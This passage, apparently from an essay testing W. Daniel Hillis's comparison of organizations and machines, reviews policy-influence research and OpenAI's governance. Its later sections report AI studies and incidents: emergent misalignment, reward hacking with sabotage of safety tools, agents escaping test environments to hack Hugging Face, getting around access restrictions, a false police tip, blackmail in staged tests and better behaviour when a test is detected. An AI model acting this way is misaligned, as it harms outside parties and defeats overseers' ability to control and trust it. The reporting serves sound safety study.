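Critics objected that average and affluent citizens mostly want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien report in *When do the Rich Win?* (quoted in Washington Monthly's *To Influence Policy You Have to Be More Than Rich*, 2016) that the two groups agree more than 90% of the time, and that the rich win only slightly more often when they disagree. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, challenged the claim that the statistical model could show who caused a policy. The political scientist Peter Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that even where the groups' preferences differ, policy ends up about the same as if politicians represented the middle and ignored the affluent.

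Gilens and Page had already accepted that average citizens often get what they want, but called this "democracy by coincidence" because it would depend on the affluent wanting it too. In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens (2015) defended that position against Enns and denied that policy matched middle-class preferences often enough to leave people satisfied. Enns agreed in his rejoinder, *Reconsidering the Middle*, that coincidental representation could be worrying, but disputed its extent and implications.

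The disagreement matters for Hillis because a government that serves people only when they happen to want what the affluent want could stop serving them, without any change in how it works, if the affluent started wanting something else.

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, has since reanalyzed the same 1,779 questions. He concentrates on a method from Gilens's earlier work, which kept only the policies where rich and poor differed by more than 10 percentage points. That sounds like the natural way to find out who wins, but it can hide the influence of the poor. An invented example shows how:

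| Support among the poor | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption if the affluent are keener | 40% | 50% | no cases |
| Chance of adoption if the affluent are less keen | no cases | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of adoption for all policies together | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In both upper rows, more support among the poor raises the chance of adoption. Yet the bottom row is flat, assuming equal numbers of the two kinds of policy at 50%. Policies that the affluent prefer are more likely to pass but have less support among the poor, so the two effects cancel, which is an example of Simpson's paradox.

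Enns tested the method on 1,000 simulated datasets in which he had given rich and poor equal influence. It still estimated almost no influence for the poor and a large influence for the affluent, very close to Gilens's estimates from the real data. But Enns could not show that the two groups actually have equal influence. After he corrected for the paradox, the method found influence for both groups even in simulations where politicians listened to only one, because the groups' preferences are too similar for these data to separate their effects.

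The 2014 article used a different method that kept all the policies, so the paradox does not directly refute it. Enns objects that its results depend heavily on an estimate of how strongly errors in the measured preferences of different income groups are correlated, and nobody knows the true figure.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”* (2026), asked Enns how much this changes the political conclusion. Policies were still more likely to pass when the affluent wanted them more than the poor did, and the polls provide little information about the very rich. Enns agreed about the very rich, but doubted that the pattern always helps the affluent. For example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a 1986 proposal to cut Medicare spending. Passing it would have matched the pattern but gone against what most of the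 affluent wanted.

Because the income groups are hard to separate, Enns also compared the public as a whole with interest groups. On a common scale, the estimate was 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. The difference between the public and business was not statistically significant. This comparison is the closest the research comes to directly testing Hillis's sentence, and it does not show that democracy serves corporations better than it serves the public. It doesn't show the reverse either, since Enns accepts that his model may not be the true one and the data still leave out individual companies.

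Research outside the United States has the same difficulty. Enns lists European studies that adopted Gilens's approach, including work by Wouter Schakel on the Netherlands and Ruben Mathisen on Norway, and argues that comparisons across countries need different methods. He also cites studies finding that policy sometimes follows the preferences of middle-income or even low-income people. These studies mostly compare richer people with poorer people, so even reliable results would not show how well governments serve corporations.

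### Organizations that changed their purpose

Sociologists call it goal displacement when an organization replaces its founding purpose with another, such as its own survival. A classic case is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the American charity behind the March of Dimes. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio, and it paid for the research that led to Jonas Salk's successful vaccine in 1955. Having largely achieved its purpose, the foundation took up new causes in 1958, chiefly birth defects, instead of closing.

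The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers for his book *The Volunteers* (1957), which came out before the change. He found that many of them valued the organization itself as well as the fight against polio, and he thought it could find a new goal, a process he called a succession of goals. That milder term seems right, because the foundation kept to polio until the vaccine arrived, and Basil O'Connor, its president from the start, then led it into birth defects. An organization that outlives its purpose fits Hillis's account, but here one of the designers openly redirected it toward a cause that few donors would have opposed, so it did not escape their control.

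It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has kept to its purpose. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in December 2015, eleven months after Hillis's essay, to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary with a limit on investors' returns. In 2025 it removed the limit and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the corporation's directors.

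OpenAI says that its mission stayed the same and only the means changed, because advanced AI turned out to need far more money than donors would give. The founders were already discussing a for-profit arm in 2017. The company also argues that a valuable business gives the foundation more to spend on the public good. Critics reply that the original structure was itself a promise. In the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (April 2025), former employees and others objected to an earlier plan under which the nonprofit would have given up control. They argued that the limit on profits and the nonprofit's authority were meant to protect the mission once a great deal of money was at stake, and that OpenAI was proposing to weaken these protections at exactly that point.

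An earlier episode gives the critics some support. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board had the legal power to control the company but could not enforce its decision. This does not prove that OpenAI's goal had changed, though, because many employees said they were defending the mission against a badly handled decision.

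### Law, elections and the question of whose goal it is

Hillis also says that organizations still serve people, and there is evidence that outside pressure helps keep them to that purpose. OpenAI dropped its plan to end its nonprofit's control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. Legal oversight preserved that part of the company's 2015 structure, though it did not restore the whole.

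Elections seem to have some effect too. Gilens and Page cite older research in which US policy agreed with majority opinion about two-thirds of the time, although they doubt that majority opinion caused the agreement. Enns cites a California study in which Brunner, Ross and Washington compared legislators' votes on 77 issues with the votes of rich and poor neighborhoods on the same proposals, and did not find that people with lower incomes had less representation. Enns also repeats other political scientists' argument that people on low and middle incomes form a majority and could vote out politicians who ignored them.

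After the collapse of Enron in 2001, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which made executives certify their companies' accounts. Graham and colleagues cite research finding that fewer firms afterwards exactly met or just beat analysts' forecasts. But the executives in their own survey, conducted after the law had passed, preferred cutting spending to adjusting the accounts. One explained that auditors can question an accounting choice but cannot readily challenge an ordinary business decision. The law may therefore have pushed some companies towards a different, possibly more expensive, way of hitting targets. The researchers add that executives may have been more willing to admit to the spending cuts.

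If companies did switch to another way of keeping earnings steady when one was closed off, they behaved as if they had a goal. Steady earnings would count as that goal under Hillis's 2019 test, which treats whatever directs an organization's actions as its goal. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require companies to have goals, is that thousands of executives made similar choices because missing a forecast put their jobs at risk.

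None of these studies can show which of the two descriptions is right. A researcher would need to replace the people while keeping the incentives, or change the incentives while keeping the people, and see which change altered the organization's direction. OpenAI replaced most of its board in 2023, but its staff, investors and chief executive stayed, so that episode cannot show which description is right either.

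An organization may stray from its purpose because people in it are protecting their careers or because its measure of success is badly chosen. The difference may hardly matter to a shareholder or a voter, since the organization does the same thing either way. It matters more for Hillis's comparison with machines, because a machine has no career to protect but its designers can give it a bad measure of success. Earnings targets involve both causes, and the survey does not show how much each contributes.

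## Experiments and incidents that test Hillis's claims about machines

Researchers can investigate what makes an AI model stray by copying it, changing its training or the way it works with others, and comparing many runs, which nobody can do with a government. Since 2025, several teams have run such experiments, which bear on Hillis's claims about machines. In 2026, AI agents also broke into real computer systems during tests, which provides some evidence from outside the laboratory.

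### Bad behavior that spread beyond its training

Developers often fine-tune a finished language model by training it further on a small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

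Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. After fine-tuning, they asked each model 44 test questions and counted answers that showed an intention to harm or control people, or that encouraged illegal or unethical acts. Wrong advice on any of the subjects produced broad misalignment, while correct advice produced none. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. For example, a model trained only on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first when a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly.

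To find out why, Wang and colleagues separated GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million components and looked for those that became more active after the bad training. They labelled the most influential one a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The training seems to have brought out a kind of character that the model had already learned from human writing. This fits Hillis's 2024 description of AI as human intelligence on an artificial substrate better than his 2015 picture of designers making mistakes.

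The effect is also fragile. About 200 good examples removed it from the model trained on insecure code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varies a good deal from one test question to another. Researchers also chose the bad training data on purpose, whereas Hillis was talking about designers who mean well.

A later study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came closer to that situation. The company's researchers trained an experimental model on real coding exercises from Claude's development, and the model learned to cheat, scoring well without doing the work. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to. The measure of success was at fault, as it partly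 was with earnings targets. When Wang and colleagues tried something similar, they found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

### Whether models have preferences of their own

A bad character isn't quite the same as a goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for something closer to one. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and made 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They then looked for scores that would predict the choices. Because a model does not always give the same answer, each outcome x has an average score μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and:

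probability of choosing x over y = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x's score averages 1 and y's averages 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If no set of scores predicts the model's choices well, its preferences are inconsistent.

The scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models showed circular preferences, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, in fewer than 1% of cases. They had some preferences that no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American.

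Models gave moderately high scores to outcomes in which an AI gained power without force. More capable models did not score these outcomes higher, and they tended to score coercive power lower. They also gave lower scores to futures in which their own preferences had changed. Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that today's models actively resist such changes.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, doubt that a single set of scores can describe a model's preferences. They had seven models compare jokes, cities, radioactive isotopes and the possible victims of a runaway car. One model would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete. Such cycles were too common to be random noise around one ranking. A mixture of rankings often predicted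 the choices better, and predicting one model's choices in the car dilemmas took nearly five rankings.

Chawla and colleagues call this a "parliament of thoughts", which is close to Minsky's idea of the mind as many loosely coupled processes. But the circles also appeared when models judged which isotope lasts longer. That question has a right answer, so some of the inconsistency may come from ignorance rather than competing values.

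A model's consistent preferences might not influence what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Three AI judges, who could not see the promised outcome, compared the entries. In the table, 50% means the change made no difference.

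| Change to the instructions | How often judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| Urging the model to do well | 76.8% |
| Calling it "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promising an outcome it ranked high instead of low | 51.2% |
| Promising a harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The models could clearly write better when something prompted them to, but their own preferences did not have this effect. They wrote worse for harmful causes, which Zhou and Ackerman picked because developers had probably trained models to avoid them. In this experiment, the values that developers had probably trained into the models affected the work more than values that nobody intended. Essay competitions are a narrow test, though, and a preference could still matter when a model has to choose between actions instead of deciding how hard to try.

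### Teams of AI agents organized like a firm

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the comparison with corporations directly. The researchers gave the same tasks either to one AI agent or to a team of agents running on the same model. In every task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. Ten tasks asked for business advice in situations based on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies. In two others, the agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

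In the consulting tasks, teams of 3 to 16 agents worked as managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business but worse on ethics, which the researchers measured mainly by Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. They also refused more tasks, but the gap was still 2.27 points when the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who did not know which system had written a proposal gave single agents 0.72 out of 1 for ethics and teams 0.38.

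The transcripts suggest how this happened. Managers divided the work, and an agent responsible only for financial projections did not consider whether the plan was ethical. When other agents objected, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. Much of this also happens in large companies, but these agents had no careers to protect. Hillis's analogy needed causes that people and machines can share, and division of labor may therefore be one of them.

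The teams, however, pursued the client's goal rather than inventing their own, and they overlooked the limits on it. The same experiment with the newer Claude Opus 4.5 showed that training also made a large difference. The table gives the ethics advantage of single agents over teams on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business advice | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
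| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap between teams and single agents with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team, and teams of GPT-5-mini struggled even to send correctly formatted emails. So putting agents into an organization can make them less aligned, but does not always. Changing the organization's structure had little effect across 90 versions of the consulting firm, which suggests that the choice of model matters more than the structure.

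### Whether more capable models fail more consistently

Hillis thought machines would go wrong as organizations do, "only more so". A machine that consistently pursued the wrong goal would be more dangerous, in the way he feared, than one that made random mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by running each task at least 30 times and splitting the error:

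error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 2 has a bias² of 4 and no variance, while a model that answers 2 half the time and −2 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. Both have the same total error, but only the first model's errors are always in the same direction.

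Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025 on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Larger models made fewer errors overall, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as random as those of smaller models or more so, though that trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to steadily pursue a wrong goal.

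That would count against Hillis's "more so", but the researchers used tasks with clear right answers and measures of success that matched what they wanted. The organizations Hillis describes go wrong when the measure doesn't match the goal. The researchers worry that with a badly chosen objective, bias would come to dominate as models improve, because a better model would pursue that objective more accurately.

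They also reported a small survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals explained their behavior. In every category, the entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. The impressions of eleven people are weak evidence, but they agree with Hillis's 2019 remark that an organization's goals can be complicated and contradict one another.

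### Breaking out of tests and wanting power

In 2026, AI agents did some of the things people might expect of a power-hungry machine. A group of OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the models wanted the answers to a test they were taking, and this was the first publicly known attack that AI agents had designed and carried out by themselves. The attacks lasted from May to late July (Olson, 2026, *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*).

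People disagreed about what this meant. The newsletter Contraptions describes two extreme readings of the record, which includes more than 70,000 messages and files. In one, hundreds of agents formed a primitive civilization with institutions, and some members sacrificed themselves for the group. In the other, OpenAI had simply secured its software badly. Olson objects to the first reading because words like "conspiracy" suggest that the agents have feelings and desires, and distract from the company's failures. A third reading, quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is that the AI was "pursuing task-success-based goals in unintended ways".

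That summer, Anthropic reported four similar incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking exercises. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It says that the models never strayed from the exercise, hid what they had done or tried to coordinate with other agents, and that in some cases they tried to stop.

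The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem with Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately connected its hacking exercise to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) were milder, and some happened during ordinary work inside the company. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on one of its tools. It also submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says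 Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic says the effects were minimal.

Most of this behavior looks like working around an obstacle to finish a task. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would presumably collect access it did not need, or keep access after the task was over. Anthropic's account of its four cases describes nothing like that. This is consistent with Pinker's view that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. It also fits Omohundro's "rational drives", since the extra access helped with the task. A false police tip does not fit either view very well, since it gained the model nothing.

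The distinction made little practical difference to Hugging Face. An agent with a harder task might need more access for longer, and its behavior would then be hard to distinguish from a hunger for power. If the civilization reading is even partly right, the explanation that the agent was trying to finish its task would also be too simple for that case.

Researchers have seen something closer to independent motives, but mostly in scenarios they staged. Anthropic describes tests in which models acted against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. In earlier tests, models resorted to blackmail. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company believes the blackmail came from internet writing about evil AI bent on self-preservation, and has removed the behavior from newer models. If Anthropic is right about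 the cause, models have already picked up something like self-interest from human writing.

### Machines that help to design machines

Hillis expected thinking machines to build machines smarter than themselves. AI models already help train and check other models. When Wang and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, GPT-4o wrote the fine-tuning examples and graded the resulting models' answers.

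When Anthropic searched for break-ins, it used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, far more than people could have read. But people set the task in both cases, and neither case produced a smarter model.

Research might speed up only a little even if AI did a substantial share of the work. If AI did a quarter of the work on a new model instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, one step after another, the project would take three-quarters as long, making it about 1.33 times as fast. The gain would be larger if AI also let researchers try many more ideas, and smaller if they spent the time they saved checking its work.

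The gains would compound only if each new model took over more of the work than the last. That is close to the cycle Dietterich described. No model in the OpenAI study or Anthropic's search had the means to repeat that cycle.

### Training a model on written values

Anthropic's method for designing values into a model starts with a document that it calls a constitution. Yuntao Bai and colleagues described the original version in *Constitutional AI* (2022), and it has two stages:

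1. The model answers a difficult request, criticizes its answer in light of one of the document's principles, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers.
2. The model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better follows a principle. These choices train a second model to score answers, and further training pushes the first model toward answers that score well.

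In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution that explains the reasons for Claude's values and gives high priority to not undermining human oversight. The company uses the document to produce training material, such as sample conversations.

This partly answers Hillis's design problem. The second stage still rewards the model for scoring well, and a model could learn to do that without following the principle behind the score. The company also chooses the values. Mazeika and colleagues instead used census data to simulate a citizens' assembly and trained a model to match its preferences. This reduced the model's political bias, although simulating an assembly does not replace asking the public.

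The incidents with Claude show that written values don't guarantee that a model will respect limits. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic searched transcripts of recent internal tests for models that had broken out of a sandbox, a closed-off test environment. The company found no breakouts where it had used its own sandbox tools, although models had exploited various setup mistakes.

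Good test results can also overstate how well a model behaves, because it may behave better when it detects signs of a test. If a model detected such signs in 90% of test scenarios and always stayed in the sandbox in those, but left it in 30% of the rest, its overall escape rate would be 3%, a tenth of its rate when it detected no signs of a test.

Suspecting a simulation could also make a model behave worse, since hacking a simulated company harms nobody. This does not seem to excuse Claude's conduct in the hacking exercises, where its instructions said that nothing was real. When researchers altered one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm and still attacked.
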